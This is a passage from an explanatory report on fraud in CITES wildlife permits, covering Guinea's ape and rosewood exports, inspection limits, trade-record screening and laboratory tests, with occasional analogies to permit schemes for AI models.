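| Karl Ammann | Up to 2011 | About 135 | 10 |
| NGOs and private investigators, via GRASP | Not given | Up to 138 | 10 |

For 2010 alone, the chimpanzee figures are closer: 61 from the NGOs, 64 from Ammann and 69 from CITES officials. The larger totals may include animals that neither government reported. Traffickers told Ammann's investigators that they could get their own Management Authority to omit a shipment from its annual report, and that the buyer should ask the importing authority to do the same.

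#### China's written confirmations

In *Great apes exported from Guinea to China from 2009 to 2011* (2014), the CITES Secretariat reports that China regarded the imports as legal, on the grounds that Guinea's Management Authority had vouched for the export permits. China said it had issued import permits for the apes only after the Authority confirmed in writing that each export permit was valid.

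If this is true, China did more than the treaty required. If the apes had really been captive-bred, the exemption would have made import permits unnecessary. China also checked with the issuing country, as CITES recommends in cases of doubt. But the reply came from the same office that had issued the permits. A corrupt official who has sold a permit has good reason to confirm it, since he would lose the customer and invite questions if he refused.

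The Secretariat noticed the growing exports in late 2010. In September 2011 it visited Guinea and asked for copies of every permit issued since 2009. The Management Authority handed over 126, none of them for chimpanzees or gorillas. China did have copies of ape permits, according to a report on the visit that Ammann quotes. Comparing the two countries' files would therefore have revealed a problem, even though each written confirmation looked fine on its own.

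China would have done better to ask whether anyone in Guinea bred chimpanzees. After its visit, the Secretariat told all members that nobody there was commercially breeding CITES-listed species, or ever had. CITES later reported that Guinea's authority had formally confirmed that the country had no commercial breeding facilities, and that the Secretariat had advised members to reject Guinean permits for animals declared as captive-bred. Even so, members kept asking the Secretariat whether individual Guinean documents were authentic.

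Save the Elephants' *CITES and the illegal trade in wildlife* argues that the fraud would have ended before the first export if countries had still been sending such permits to Geneva for checking, as they once did. This is plausible because staff there could have asked about the breeding facility without depending on Guinea for the answer. But they might not have caught the fraud. A former Secretariat staff member told Ammann that fraud was already a serious problem when the office was checking up to 50 permits a day.

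Ammann also accuses the Secretariat of covering up the affair. The Secretariat calls such allegations defamatory and inconsistent with the facts. It points out that it drew international attention to the trade in 2011 and that criminal investigations are a matter for national police.

#### A test in the Congo

In 2014, Ammann's investigators posed as an Indonesian animal dealer and paid $1,000 to a trafficker in Guinea, who sent them a Congolese export permit for two chimpanzees. It was a clumsy fake with the signature of a former head of the Congolese Management Authority. When they complained, the trafficker sent a second permit, backdated, with the new head's signature and a CITES security stamp.

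The investigators then wrote to the Congolese authority from a Gmail account, pretending to be Indonesian officials, and asked whether the second permit was valid. The authority said it was, citing a chimpanzee export quota that did not exist. It also asked the supposed officials to issue an import permit, which for a wild Appendix I animal should have been issued before the export permit.

This is one test, reported by a campaigner, but it supports the obvious reading of the Guinean case, that written confirmation is weak evidence when the office giving it may be part of the fraud. The trafficker seems to have expected the enquiry. He had told the investigators that he was negotiating with the Congolese office's new director.

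#### Arrest, sentence and pardon

Ansoumane Doumbouya ran Guinea's CITES office from 2008 to 2013, according to Free the Apes. He also commanded the national brigade responsible for fighting the illegal wildlife trade. The campaigners say a false permit could earn him up to $3,000 for a chimpanzee and $5,000 for a gorilla. According to Karl Ammann, the Secretariat's 2011 mission heard that he had instructions to leave signed permits in the office whenever he was away. If so, comparing the signature on a permit with a sample would not have exposed the fraud, because the signature was real.

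Doumbouya lost the post but kept a stock of old permits. He went on signing and selling them until 21 August 2015, when the authorities arrested him with blank export permits in his possession. GRASP credited the arrest to a long undercover investigation by INTERPOL's bureau in Guinea and two groups that investigate wildlife crime. A court sentenced him to 18 months in prison, although he had faced up to ten years.

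President Alpha Condé then pardoned Doumbouya while his appeal was still pending. Free the Apes took this as a sign of corruption at the top, and said that Guinean law allows a pardon only once a case has finished. CITES's *Application of Article XIII in Guinea* (2019), which covers the Secretariat's return to Guinea in January 2019, does not name Doumbouya but says that one of the main offenders had served 12 months of an 18-month sentence. Several people told the mission that his early release was part of a routine decision to pardon prisoners and "might have been a mistake". The mission also heard that the president had ruled out further pardons for such crimes.

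### What $4,000 buys

For BBC News' *The secret trade in baby chimps*, reporters posing as buyers obtained two permits to export chimpanzees, at $4,000 each. One, from traders in Cairo, had spelling mistakes and other errors, and its signature and stamp appeared to be those of a Jordanian official. It also gave an address the reporters had invented, and a quick internet search would have shown that no CITES-registered institution existed there.

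The second permit came from a young dealer in Guinea and looked genuine. It was a CITES form with false details and the signature and stamp of Liberia's national parks. The BBC does not say whether a Liberian official sold the form or someone stole or copied it, and a customs officer would also have struggled to tell from the permit. If the form was stolen or copied, checking with an honest office in Liberia could have exposed it, but if a corrupt official had sold it, the office might have confirmed it as valid.

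The investigation shows that such permits were for sale, but it doesn't show whether they would have worked. The Cairo traders backed out before delivering an animal. The Guinean dealer led the reporters to a house in Abidjan, where police rescued a baby chimpanzee and arrested him. John Scanlon, then CITES secretary-general, said he was "dismayed" but not shocked. He thought the permit system was sound overall and hoped electronic permits would be harder to fake.

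A baby chimpanzee sold for about $12,500, so a permit cost roughly a third as much. By one account, the poacher who caught the Abidjan chimpanzee received about €300. Ammann's dealers charged more for permits with code C than with code W, which makes sense if Appendix I animals need code C to cross the border. They also offered to ship apes without an ape permit by hiding them among common monkeys that had valid papers. Inspecting the crates might prevent this, but better permits would not.

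### Colombia and Mexico

Much of this evidence is more than ten years old, but *An Illusion of Legality* (Scotland and Weeden, 2025), a study from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that the problem persists. It draws on a review of published material and interviews with 30 officials and specialists about Colombia and Mexico.

Colombia farms caimans, small relatives of the alligator, for their skins. Experts estimated in 2016 that about a third of the caiman skins exported since 1990, more than 4 million, came illegally from the wild. Farm owners had allegedly paid independent technical experts to exaggerate how many animals the farms held, which earned them larger export quotas. They then filled the quotas with both farmed and wild skins, all under code C. The permit officials could have been honest, because the corruption happened before the figures reached them. A permit for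 AI models would have the same weakness if it relied on technical reports from assessors the developer chose and paid.

Since 2007, Colombian farms have had to remove one particular scale from each hatchling's tail, leaving a scar that inspectors can find on the finished skin. Some farms reportedly got around this check by cutting the same scale from wild hatchlings, or by claiming that unscarred skins came from stock older than the rule.

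The concerns in Mexico are about animals that the authorities have confiscated and placed in private sanctuaries. A keeper may report such an animal as dead or stolen and then sell it as captive-bred, and inspectors often accept the report because they lack the staff to verify deaths. CITES has an origin code, "I", for confiscated animals. According to Scotland and Weeden, exporters using it do not have to prove that the animal was legally acquired. Mexico's environment ministry is supposed to require proof of an official ruling on the confiscation, but reportedly seldom gets it because cases are hard to conclude.

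In 2024 the ministry reportedly investigated 13 officials in its wildlife directorate, which issues Mexico's CITES permits, over allegations that included altering documents and approving illicit transactions. The ministry had not published the outcome by the time of the study. Scotland and Weeden found no conclusive evidence of corruption, and note that it is hard to rule out that an official approved an export simply for the animal's own good. Their study is therefore better evidence of where the Mexican system is open to abuse than of how often it is abused.

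Importing countries often don't check whether permits are valid. Interviewees described cases in which the importing authority repeatedly failed to send the exporting country a routine message that would have settled the question. Officials may also be reluctant to question a permit because doing so can mean accusing another government of corruption.

Courts can make permits even harder to challenge. In September 2025, India's Supreme Court cleared Vantara, a large private animal centre that had received animals from Mexico and many other countries. The court ruled that it was unacceptable "to dispute the validity" of permits once authorities had issued them. The CITES Secretariat visited Vantara the same month and later raised concerns about several of its imports. In allAfrica's *Great Apes Are Humans' Closest Relatives, but Many Are Endangered*, the zoo specialist Matyas Liptovszky notes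 that chimpanzees arrived at Vantara as captive animals from countries where he knows of no facility that breeds them. Vantara says that CITES found all its transfers legitimate and transparent.

### More certificates than timber

When the Secretariat visited Guinea in 2019, after the ape scandal, everyone it consulted, including NGOs, believed that permit fraud had stopped. There had been little opportunity to test this, because commercial trade had been suspended since 2013. Guinea had begun to require two signatures on each permit to reduce the risk of fraud, but the five permits it issued in 2018, all for chimpanzee research samples, each had only one.

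Guinea had a stockpile of West African rosewood that it said dated from before the CITES rules applied to the species. In 2021, CITES members made an exception to the suspension so that Guinea could sell up to 14,000 cubic metres of the wood. An inventory that June found 12,882 cubic metres. According to CITES's *Application of Article XIII in Guinea* (2025), the Management Authority then issued more than 350 certificates in 2022 and 2023 for over 20,000 cubic metres, at least 55% more than the inventory had found.

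Guinea's explanations do not account for the whole gap. The commission overseeing the sale said the inventory was wrong and the true figure was 14,000 cubic metres, which is still about 6,000 short. The Management Authority said many of the certificates had been declared invalid, but never sent the Secretariat a list of them. Photographs from China showed old grey or blackish logs alongside reddish ones that were probably cut more recently. Exporters also shipped a significant amount of wood without a valid certificate.

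The Secretariat found the excess by asking China's Management Authority and the shipping company how much wood the certificates covered. It could compare their answers with a fixed total, which nobody had for Guinea's chimpanzees. The check came too late to stop the shipments. By 2025, Guinea was planning to bring 422 containers of illegally traded rosewood back from China, which it expected to cost more than the original sale had earned. The environment minister had suspended both members of the Management Authority in October 2023, though they kept their jobs in the forestry department. Guinea had given the Secretariat no detailed information about any prosecutions.

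### Forged permits and false ones

When a permit is counterfeit, altered, reused or made from a stolen blank, the paper at the border does not match an honest issuer's records. The issuer never used that number, or approved different animals, or knows that the permit has already been used. Better documents and quicker access to the records can defeat this kind of fraud, and electronic permits are an obvious way to provide both.

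An officially issued permit that contains false information still matches the records, whether the official who signed it took a bribe or believed a dishonest farm. Outhwaite expects electronic permits to work better against petty corruption among junior staff than against senior officials, who may control the system or the people monitoring it. A corrupt issuer can also get a bad forgery accepted by vouching for it, as the Congolese office apparently did in 2014.

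Exposing a false permit takes evidence that the issuer does not control. In Guinea, that evidence was the lack of any ape-breeding facility, the shipping company's figures and the colour of the logs. A regulator could sign an AI transfer permit cryptographically, which would make it very hard to forge or alter. But the signature would prove only that the regulator had approved the transfer, not that the developer had told the truth about the model.

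## What can customs officers and trade records detect?

A customs officer can check whether the animals in a crate match their permit. Researchers can later compare what the exporting and importing countries recorded, and a laboratory can sometimes tell a captive-bred animal from a wild-caught one. These checks work best against careless fraud, because a laundered animal with a genuine permit and consistent records will pass most of them.

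### What an inspector sees

In the United States, wildlife inspectors work for the Fish and Wildlife Service rather than customs. Under the Service's manual, *Wildlife Inspection Policy and Procedures*, they review the papers for each shipment, including the import declaration, any CITES permit, the waybill and the invoice. They check that the papers are authentic and consistent. The inspector decides whether to open the crate based on the species, its origin, the papers and any intelligence. An inspector who finds nothing wrong stamps the declaration "cleared", but under the manual this "does not certify the legality of the shipment".

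An inspector who does open the crate has to count the animals, check any bands or tags, and identify the species. CITES covers tens of thousands of species, too many for anyone to know by sight. In Alaska Public Media's *'Hey, this box stinks'* (2026), Chris Andrews, who has been an inspector for three decades and works at Anchorage airport, describes finding 400 baby turtles of 12 species in a pair of snow boots. He had to use a terrarium book to identify them.

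Even an inspector who identifies the species correctly usually can't tell whether the animal hatched on a farm. A green python from a cage in Jakarta looks like one from a forest in New Guinea. Scars, ticks or poor condition may suggest that an animal came from the wild, but farmed animals can also be in poor condition, and a healthy wild hatchling may have none of these signs.

Live animals add time pressure. According to CustomsMobile's *Unavailability of Service officers*, which reproduces the federal rule, importers must give at least 48 hours' notice of a live shipment. If no wildlife inspector is available within a reasonable time, an ordinary customs officer may release the animals, and the Fish and Wildlife Service can inspect them later. If an inspector asks the issuing country about a foreign permit and gets no answer within 30 days, the inspector must decide based on the information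 available.

Meanwhile, someone has to house and feed the animals, and the importer can claim compensation for any that die in the agency's care. The agency's acting deputy director, Miko (2025), told Congress in *Pending Legislation* that it intercepted 72,989 live animals between 2019 and early June 2025, or about 31 a day, and that it lacked the capacity to care for them long term.

### Inspectors, ports and opened crates

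Miko put the number of American wildlife inspectors at about 129. In 2024 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service was responsible for 185,762 declared shipments at 18 ports. Its *Budget Justifications and Performance Information Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) gives a total of over 195,000 for fiscal year 2025, when the agency had the equivalent of 135 full-time port inspection posts. Both years work out at about 1,440 shipments per inspector, or roughly six per working day. The agency expects to have 185 posts in 2027, funded by fees, which would reduce the load to between four and five a day if trade stayed the same.

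Even six shipments a day can be hard to inspect, because a single shipment can contain thousands of animals. Inspectors also have to look for undeclared wildlife in passengers' luggage, the mail and ordinary cargo. Some places have few inspectors. Ed Newcomer, a retired agent, told a congressional panel in January 2026 that he had heard from contacts that the Port of Seattle had only one wildlife inspector (Doyle 2026, *Ex-special agent urges more resources against illegal wildlife trade*). The seaports of Seattle and Tacoma together handled more than 23 million tonnes of containerised cargo in 2024.

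The official totals count shipments that inspectors processed, whether or not they opened the crates, and a current figure for the share opened is hard to find. GAO's *Wildlife Inspection Program Needs Strengthening*, a 1994 report by the US Congress's audit office, found that inspectors did not physically examine most wildlife shipments, but this finding is too old to serve as a current rate. eCFR's *Inspection and Clearance of Wildlife*, the government's online text of the rules, allows officers to detain and inspect any package, so the shortage of inspections is not due to a lack of legal power.

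Comparable figures are even harder to find for exporting and transit countries, including Thailand, a hub of the Asian reptile trade. Transit is also a weak point in the United States, where shippers do not normally have to declare wildlife that is only passing through between two other countries, although CITES species still need valid permits.

Permits offer some evidence of what happens at departure. None of the more than 100 permits that Karl Ammann collected, for apes and other animals, had the required customs endorsement. Pinnock's *Markets of Death, Part Two* reports that a permit for two tortoises had been used for two elephants, and another for grey parrots had been used for four manatees bound for China. An inspector could have spotted either substitution without specialist knowledge.

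Permits that came mostly from traders under investigation are not a fair sample. Some may never have accompanied an animal, so customs would have had no reason to stamp them. Still, if customs officers in the countries concerned routinely checked exports, at least a few of the permits should have carried a stamp.

### How researchers screen trade records

CITES members report their imports and exports every year. The database of these reports holds more than 25 million records, which list the species, quantity, origin code, purpose of trade and countries involved. A shipment between two members should therefore appear in both countries' reports. Researchers can compare the two entries with each other and with outside facts, such as where the species lives, which farms are on the CITES register, or how many young the farms could have bred.

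In *Assessing and improving the veracity of international trade in captive-bred animals*, Morton, Nijman and Edwards (2024) built tests from the criteria CITES uses to pick out suspicious captive-bred trade for review. They applied the tests to 39,167 records from 2000 to 2020, covering 53.7 million animals.

One test flagged 37,835 animals, or 1.8% of trade volume, because their exporters claimed to have bred them at a registered Appendix I facility that did not exist. The 1.8% must be a share of a smaller group of about 2.1 million animals, presumably those declared under code D, because 37,835 is less than 0.1% of 53.7 million. Another test found few shipments that the exporting country reported as captive-bred and the importing country recorded as wild.

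These low rates are mildly reassuring about the quality of the records, but they don't show that laundering is rare. The register test cannot detect laundered green pythons, because farms that breed Appendix II species do not have to register with CITES. Comparing origin codes has a more basic weakness, which is that if the importing country copies the code from the exporter's permit, a false C will appear in both countries' reports and the codes will match.

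#### Thailand's missing exporters

*The Role of Thailand in the International Trade in CITES-Listed Live Reptiles* (Nijman and Shepherd, 2011) shows that weakness. Thailand imported 75,594 live CITES-listed reptiles and amphibians between 1990 and 2007, 79% of them declared as captive-bred. Thailand and the exporting countries reported the same origin codes but widely different numbers of animals. Their totals differed by 2,024 for captive-bred leopard tortoises, 1,250 for Indian star tortoises and 1,242 for African spurred tortoises.

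The largest discrepancy involved Kazakhstan. Thailand reported importing 10,078 captive-bred animals of 51 species from there between 2004 and 2006, including more than 4,000 chameleons, but Kazakhstan reported no exports of captive-bred reptiles or amphibians to any country. The animals had supposedly reached Thailand through Lebanon and Macao. Lebanon had not joined CITES at the time, so it filed no reports that anyone could check.

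In 2006 Macao reported sending 102 reptiles on to Thailand, but 78 of them had no matching record of arrival in Macao. Six were chameleons declared as wild-caught in Tanzania, where their species does not live.

#### "Wild" reptiles from Germany

The US Fish and Wildlife Service keeps a database of wildlife imports, which includes species that CITES does not cover. In *Mapping the global dimensions of US wildlife imports*, Marshall, Strine and colleagues (2025) compared the database's records for 2000 to 2022 with maps of where species live, and found that many species had entered the country as "wild" animals from places where they do not occur in the wild. Among land mammals, 39.5% of the traded species from Canada and 46.4% of those from South Africa were not native to the exporting country.

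Germany is the oddest case. It supplied 813 species of reptile, more than any other country. For 29% of those species, or about 236, importers declared at least some of the animals as wild, but Germany has fewer than 20 native reptile species.

One explanation is that traders smuggled the animals out of countries that ban their export, then shipped them from Germany as if they were legal. Marshall and colleagues consider this possible, especially for reptiles from Europe. They also note that the database may record an animal as wild if the importer leaves the origin blank. This could account for much of the German pattern, because only 7% of the individual reptiles from Germany were recorded as wild, and a trader laundering an animal would usually prefer to call it captive-bred. The maps may also omit some species that live in Germany, but they are very unlikely to omit more than 200.

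### Why a mismatch is not proof of crime

Suppose a country issues a permit in November for 100 tortoises. The exporter finds a buyer for only 60 and ships them in January, while the permit is still valid. If the exporting country reports the permits it issued and the importing country reports the animals that arrived, their reports will look like this:

| | Exporting country reports | Importing country reports |
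|---|---|---|
| Year of the permit | 100 | 0 |
| Following year | 0 | 60 |

Neither annual total matches, and 40 tortoises seem to have disappeared, but nobody has broken a rule. This is a common problem with CITES data. *Genetic guidelines for translocations*, a study of lions that used the CITES database, warns that its numbers reflect intended trade and will differ from the number of animals actually moved. *China's International Trade of Parrots from 1981 to 2022* adds that some importing countries fail to report trade at all. Clerks can also choose the wrong species, enter the wrong code or confuse an animal's country of origin with the last country it passed through.

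Not all of these explanations fit every mismatch. Unused permits make reported exports larger than reported imports, so they cannot explain why Thailand recorded importing 10,078 animals that Kazakhstan did not record exporting. A shipment that crossed into a new year cannot explain it either, because Kazakhstan reported nothing for the whole period. Either Kazakhstan's authorities failed to report a substantial trade, or someone invented the animals' origin. An inspection of the supposed breeding farms could have shown which.

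Screening is therefore useful for deciding where to inspect, but it is slow, because full statistics for a species generally take about two years to become available. It also reveals little about unreported trade, or about whether a rise in declared trade has a lawful cause. *From Forest Extraction to Digital Markets*, a review of the illegal trade in macaws, makes both points. It recommends judging origin codes against a species' biology, as the breeding-capacity test does.

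### Can a laboratory tell?

Laboratories can look for traces of an animal's diet or surroundings in its tissue, or compare its DNA with that of its supposed parents.

| Test | What it measures | Known error rate | Reference samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable isotopes | Heavy and light forms of carbon and nitrogen, which reflect diet | 2 of 23 echidna quills | Wild and captive animals of the same species, with diets like those of the animals under test |
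| Elements, by X-ray | Amounts of elements such as calcium, nickel and zinc | 4% of points scanned, but none of the 23 quills overall | The same |
| DNA parentage | Inherited variants that an animal should share with its parents | Varies with the number of variants and how closely related the candidates are | All the possible parents on the farm |

The error rates for the isotope and X-ray tests come from *Novel detection of provenance in the illegal wildlife trade using elemental data* (Brandis, Meagher and colleagues, 2018). They studied short-beaked echidnas, the species that Indonesia's breeding plan allowed farms to produce in implausible numbers. Quills, like hair, feathers and scales, stop changing once grown, so they record what the animal was eating as they grew.

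#### Isotopes

Nitrogen and carbon atoms come in slightly different weights, and the mix in an animal's tissue depends on its food. The zoo echidnas ate a richer diet than the ants and termites available in the wild, and their quills contained more heavy nitrogen. The two groups barely separated, with wild quills ranging from 4.20 to 7.16 on the standard scale and captive ones from 7.20 to 11.62. A computer model that used both nitrogen and carbon misclassified one of 12 captive quills and one of 11 wild ones.

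Suppose a border inspector tested 100 animals declared as captive-bred, of which 10 were really wild. At those rates, the test should flag about nine of the wild animals and seven or eight of the 90 captive-bred ones, so nearly half of the accusations would be false. An inspector could reasonably use such a result to decide which farm to visit, but it would be poor grounds on its own for seizing an animal.

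#### Elements

In the X-ray test, a scanner fires X-rays at the quill, and each element in it emits X-rays of a characteristic energy. Brandis and colleagues measured 24 elements every 0.2 millimetres, at a total of 4,627 points across the 23 quills. Their computer model misclassified 185 of those points, but the majority classification for each quill was correct for all 23.

This is a promising result from a small sample. A test that misclassified 12% of quills would still classify all 23 correctly about one time in twenty. All the captive echidnas lived at the same Sydney zoo and ate the same food, and the wild ones came from within 290 kilometres of the city. Farms in Indonesia use different food and water, so a laboratory would need samples from there before it could trust the method on Indonesian exports.

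The captive animals had lived at the zoo for between 22 months and 20 years, so the test can detect a long stay in captivity but not whether an animal was born there. It correctly identified a wild echidna that had spent 188 days in care, which suggests that traders could not disguise a wild adult by keeping it for a few months. A hatchling caught in the forest and raised on a farm would be much harder to detect, as would young born in captivity to a female caught while pregnant, because they have spent their whole lives in a cage.

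#### DNA parentage

A parentage test compares an animal's DNA with that of its supposed parents at places called markers. At each marker, the animal has one variant from its mother and one from its father. If it has a variant that neither supposed parent carries, they are probably not both its parents. Rare mutations and laboratory errors can produce a false mismatch, so laboratories check many markers.

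The test becomes powerful quickly as markers are added. For illustration, suppose that an unrelated animal has an even chance of fitting a given pair of parents at each marker, and that the markers are independent. With 20 markers, the chance that it fits at all of them is

(1/2)²⁰ ≈ 1 in 1,050,000.

Even if the farm had 100 breeding pairs, an unrelated animal would match one of them by chance only about once in 10,500 tests. A chance match is more likely if the farm took its breeding stock from the same small forest as the tested animal, since close relatives share many variants.

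The laboratory also needs DNA from every possible parent, and someone other than the farmer should collect it. Otherwise, a farm could submit samples from wild adults and their wild young and claim that it had bred the young from those adults. Tests of whether one AI model descends from another also need something to compare the model with.

#### Why these tests seldom reach the border

Brandis and colleagues write that isotope and genetic testing are expensive, need demanding sample preparation and cannot be done on the spot. Isotope analysis also destroys the sample. The team was testing handheld X-ray devices on wild and captive animals, but these devices typically measure only a few elements.

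Even with a cheap device, an inspector would need reference data for the right species and region. An inspector who found 12 species in a pair of snow boots would need 12 sets of data. The results would also have to arrive while the animals were still healthy and the importer was still waiting. Laboratory tests are easier to use in a criminal investigation, where the animals or their parts are already evidence and a few weeks' delay matters less.

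The Fish and Wildlife Service runs what it calls the world's only full-service forensic laboratory devoted exclusively to wildlife law enforcement. The laboratory identifies species from parts and products, examines causes of death and helps prosecutors link suspects to crime scenes. In its 2027 budget, the agency requests no money for the fund that repairs and replaces its scientific instruments. The fund received $910,000 in 2026.

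### What seizures can and cannot measure

Seizures are the most visible product of border checks, and it is tempting to treat them as a measure of wildlife crime. But the number of seizures depends on both the number of illegal shipments and the chance that officers find each one:

seizures = illegal shipments × share detected.

If smugglers send 1,000 shipments a year and officers find 5% of them, there will be 50 seizures. Seizures would double to 100 if the government hired enough inspectors to find 10% of the same 1,000 shipments, or if smugglers sent 2,000 shipments and officers still found 5%. Readers cannot tell from the seizure total alone whether smuggling or detection increased.

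Estimates of the illegal trade depend heavily on the detection rate, which is unknown. Marshall, Strine and Hughes (2020), in *Thousands of reptile species threatened by under-regulated global trade*, found that seized animals made up 0.2% of the individual reptiles in US import records. If officers seize one illegal reptile in ten, the illegal trade equals about 2% of the recorded trade. If they seize one in a hundred, it equals about 20%. The 1994 audit report cites the Fish and Wildlife Service's estimate that it was detecting less than 10% of illegal wildlife trade, but the auditors said nobody could determine the true extent of that trade.

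Luck also affects seizure figures. In autumn 2025, an airport employee in Anchorage told Andrews that a box labelled "car parts" stank. It contained shark fins bound for Hong Kong, and the resulting investigation led to the seizure of 1,600 pounds of fins around the country, from nearly 17,000 sharks. Andrews told Alaska Public Media that his team would have missed the shipment if it hadn't smelled. That year's figures could then have left out all of those sharks.

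Officers could better estimate the share of declared shipments that contain something illegal by opening some at random instead of only the suspicious ones. If they opened 400 randomly chosen shipments and found something illegal in eight, the true share would probably be between 1% and 4%. But this would reveal only what an officer can recognise on opening a crate, such as a hidden animal, a wrong species or a false count. A wild python with a genuine captive-bred permit would count as a lawful import, and it would be missing from seizure totals too, however many inspectors there were.

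## What have CITES members done about false declarations, and has it worked?

Border officers can rarely tell whether an animal was bred in captivity, so in 2016 CITES members agreed to question exporting governments instead. Their review of trade in animals reported as produced in captivity examines one species from one country at a time, and it can end with a call on all members to stop that trade. Some exporters have corrected their permits or halted exports as a result. Others have ignored the questions for years, and the best-known case, Cambodia's export of monkeys for laboratories, is still in dispute.

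### How the captive-trade review works

CITES's *Resolution Conf. 17.7 (Rev. CoP19)* sets out the procedure. A round begins after a full conference of the members. The CITES Secretariat, or consultants it hires, goes through the latest five years of trade records and looks for suspicious pairs of species and country. There are seven criteria:

- a sharp rise in animals declared as captive-produced
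- large numbers of such animals
- a switch from wild to captive origin codes
- different codes in the exporter's and importer's reports
- apparent misuse of a code, such as D for an unregistered farm
- exports from a country outside the species' range that has no record of importing breeding stock
- a species that is known to be hard to breed

After the first round, members added the last criterion, which is the most likely to catch a case like Indonesia's farmed echidnas. They can also refer cases themselves, with evidence, and ask for an urgent review outside the normal round.

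The Animals Committee, which advises CITES on the science of animal trade, chooses a limited number of species-country pairs and writes questions for each country. The Secretariat sends these within 30 days, and the country gets at least 60 days to reply. The country has to show that it is using the right origin codes by explaining where its farms got their founding animals, how many young they produce, how many die, and how often they add animals from the wild.

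The Animals Committee then decides whether the trade complies with the treaty. If it does, the case closes. If not, the Animals Committee drafts recommendations with deadlines, and the Standing Committee, which runs CITES between conferences, revises and endorses them. The Secretariat monitors what the country does next. If the country falls short, the Standing Committee can, "as a last resort", recommend that all members suspend trade in that species with that country. The suspension should end only when the country shows that it complies, and the Standing Committee is supposed to review any suspension that lasts more than two years.

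The procedure does not require anyone from outside the country to inspect a farm. Most of the evidence comes from the government under review, which often gets it from the farms. The Secretariat does this work "subject to available resources". The European Union, Switzerland and the United States paid for the first screening, and the Secretariat could not afford to search published reports for further cases.

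### What happened to 44 cases

In CITES's *Review of trade in animal specimens reported as produced in captivity* (2017), consultants flagged 227 species-country pairs. The Animals Committee took up 23 cases that year and 21 more in 2023. According to CITES's *Implementation of Resolution Conf. 17.7 (Rev. CoP19)* (2025), a Secretariat paper for a February 2025 meeting, 14 of the 44 cases were still open.

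The Committee closed eleven cases at a single meeting in July 2024. One concerned Indonesia's tokay geckos, which made up most of the country's implausible breeding plan for 2016. The Committee closes a case when it no longer sees a reason to pursue it, even if it hasn't established where the animals hatched.

By November 2025, the Secretariat thought eight more cases could close. *Implementation of Resolution Conf. 17.7 (Rev. CoP19)* (CITES, 2025), its paper for that month's meeting, describes some changes in conduct. Uzbekistan, which exports steppe tortoises, reported that its farms had taken 42,157 tortoises from the wild for breeding between 2008 and 2022. Only one farm was keeping any offspring to breed from, so the farms could not yet produce a second generation. Uzbekistan has stopped using code C for these tortoises. Buyers and officials now get a more accurate label, but the wild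 population may be no better off, because the farms can still export the tortoises under other codes.

Egypt went further. Its farms had been breeding Egyptian tortoises, an Appendix I species, but none were on the CITES register. By November 2025, Egypt had halted exports for more than a year, and it accepted a published export quota of zero until the farms are registered.

Jordan's answers raised new doubts. It reported one farm for spur-thighed tortoises, with about 230 breeding adults that produced 1,000 eggs but only 100 to 120 young a year. It gave a mortality rate of 5%, which fits those figures only if most of the eggs never hatched. Photographs of the farm also worried the Animals Committee. The Secretariat proposed setting a zero quota and urging Jordan to make sure the farm was "suitably equipped to house and care for the species". The treaty uses nearly the same words about importers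 of Appendix I animals, so the review at least allows questions about welfare at the exporting end.

Benin and Mali show how slowly the review can move when a country doesn't answer. It took more than eight years to reach a proposal to suspend trade, its strongest measure. The Animals Committee selected the two countries' African spurred tortoises in July 2017. In March 2022 the Standing Committee asked both countries to prove that the breeding stock was legal and that the farms could produce the numbers they reported. Neither had replied by the Committee's meeting in November 2023, according to CITES. The Secretariat wrote again in August 2024 and March 2025, got no answer, and proposed the suspension in November 2025. Benin already had a zero quota for tortoises under code C.

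### Registers, suspensions, import rules and electronic permits

The review deals with false claims on genuine permits. The other remedies reach different kinds of fraud, and some of them are much older.

| Remedy | Fraud it can reach | What it misses | Use now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of breeding farms | False captive-bred claims for Appendix I species bred for sale | Appendix II species, and farms whose founding stock has unclear papers | Required, but some exporters have not registered their farms |
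| Suspension of a country's trade | Any permit fraud, if importing countries obey | Smuggling without permits, and old permits that importers still accept | Guinea since 2013, among others |
| Stricter import rules | False claims that the exporting authority believes or has been paid to accept | Animals that go to countries with weaker rules | Up to each importing country; the US and EU have both used them |
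| Electronic permits | Counterfeits, alterations, reuse and stolen blanks | False information that an applicant or official enters | Some members have systems, but a reliable count is hard to find |

Registration is supposed to let other countries examine a farm's claims before the farm sells an Appendix I animal. A government can skip that step, as Egypt did with its unregistered tortoise farms. Richer members have also had trouble with these rules. The Geneva Environment Network (2023) lists the European Union's handling of captive-bred Appendix I animals among the compliance problems before the Standing Committee that year.

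#### Suspending a whole country

When CITES suspends trade with a country, importing countries refuse all of its permits, so they don't have to decide which ones to trust. CITES suspended commercial trade with Guinea in 2013, after the ape exports. Permit abuse continued, first with old permits and later with rosewood certificates, and the Standing Committee was still revising its recommendations to Guinea in February 2025, according to CITES.

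The suspension has limited the damage for more than a decade by closing the lawful market, but it has not produced a permit office that other countries can trust. It also shuts out any honest exporters.

Governments seem to mind being suspended. *Good news from CITES (CoP20) for almost all the species*, by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reports that Laos lobbied to end its suspension and claimed losses of $67 million. Laos had an incentive to exaggerate its losses, but it probably would not have lobbied against a suspension that importers were ignoring.

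#### Asking the importer for proof

CITES lets any member adopt stricter rules than the treaty requires. The most useful of these rules make importers supply evidence that doesn't come from the exporting country's permit office. After US prosecutors brought charges over Cambodian monkeys in 2022, the Fish and Wildlife Service refused entry to any that importers could not prove were captive-bred. According to PETA's *International Committee Keeps Spotlight on Illegal Monkey Trade* (2024), this left the legal status of more than 1,000 monkeys unresolved.

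An importing country that rejects live animals, as with the monkeys, has to decide where they will go, and sending them back may return them to the people who laundered them. Import bans can also move the fraud elsewhere, as when Indonesian dealers avoided a European ban by shipping through companies the ban did not cover.

The United States has not taken the further step of protecting the species under its own law. According to Mongabay's *US declines to protect endangered monkeys used in medical research* (2026), the Fish and Wildlife Service has twice declined to consider doing so, although the monkey's population has fallen by at least half in 30 years.

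#### Permits that a computer can check

The office that issues an electronic permit stores it as data and gives it a number or scannable code. A border officer scans the code, and the software checks the permit against the issuer's record and marks it as used. That would stop a dealer from sending one parrot permit back to Kinshasa for a second and third shipment.

Software can also apply rules before it issues a permit. It can reject code D if the farm is not on the register, or stop issuing certificates once a quota is full. A limit of 14,000 cubic metres would have blocked much of the paperwork for Guinea's excess rosewood if no official could override it, but the software would still have accepted Jakarta's laundered green pythons.

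Progress has been uneven. Electronic permits were on the Standing Committee's agenda in November 2026, according to Geneva Environment Network's *81st Meeting of the CITES Standing Committee* (2026), and the United Arab Emirates held a side event about its own system.

### Cambodia's laboratory monkeys

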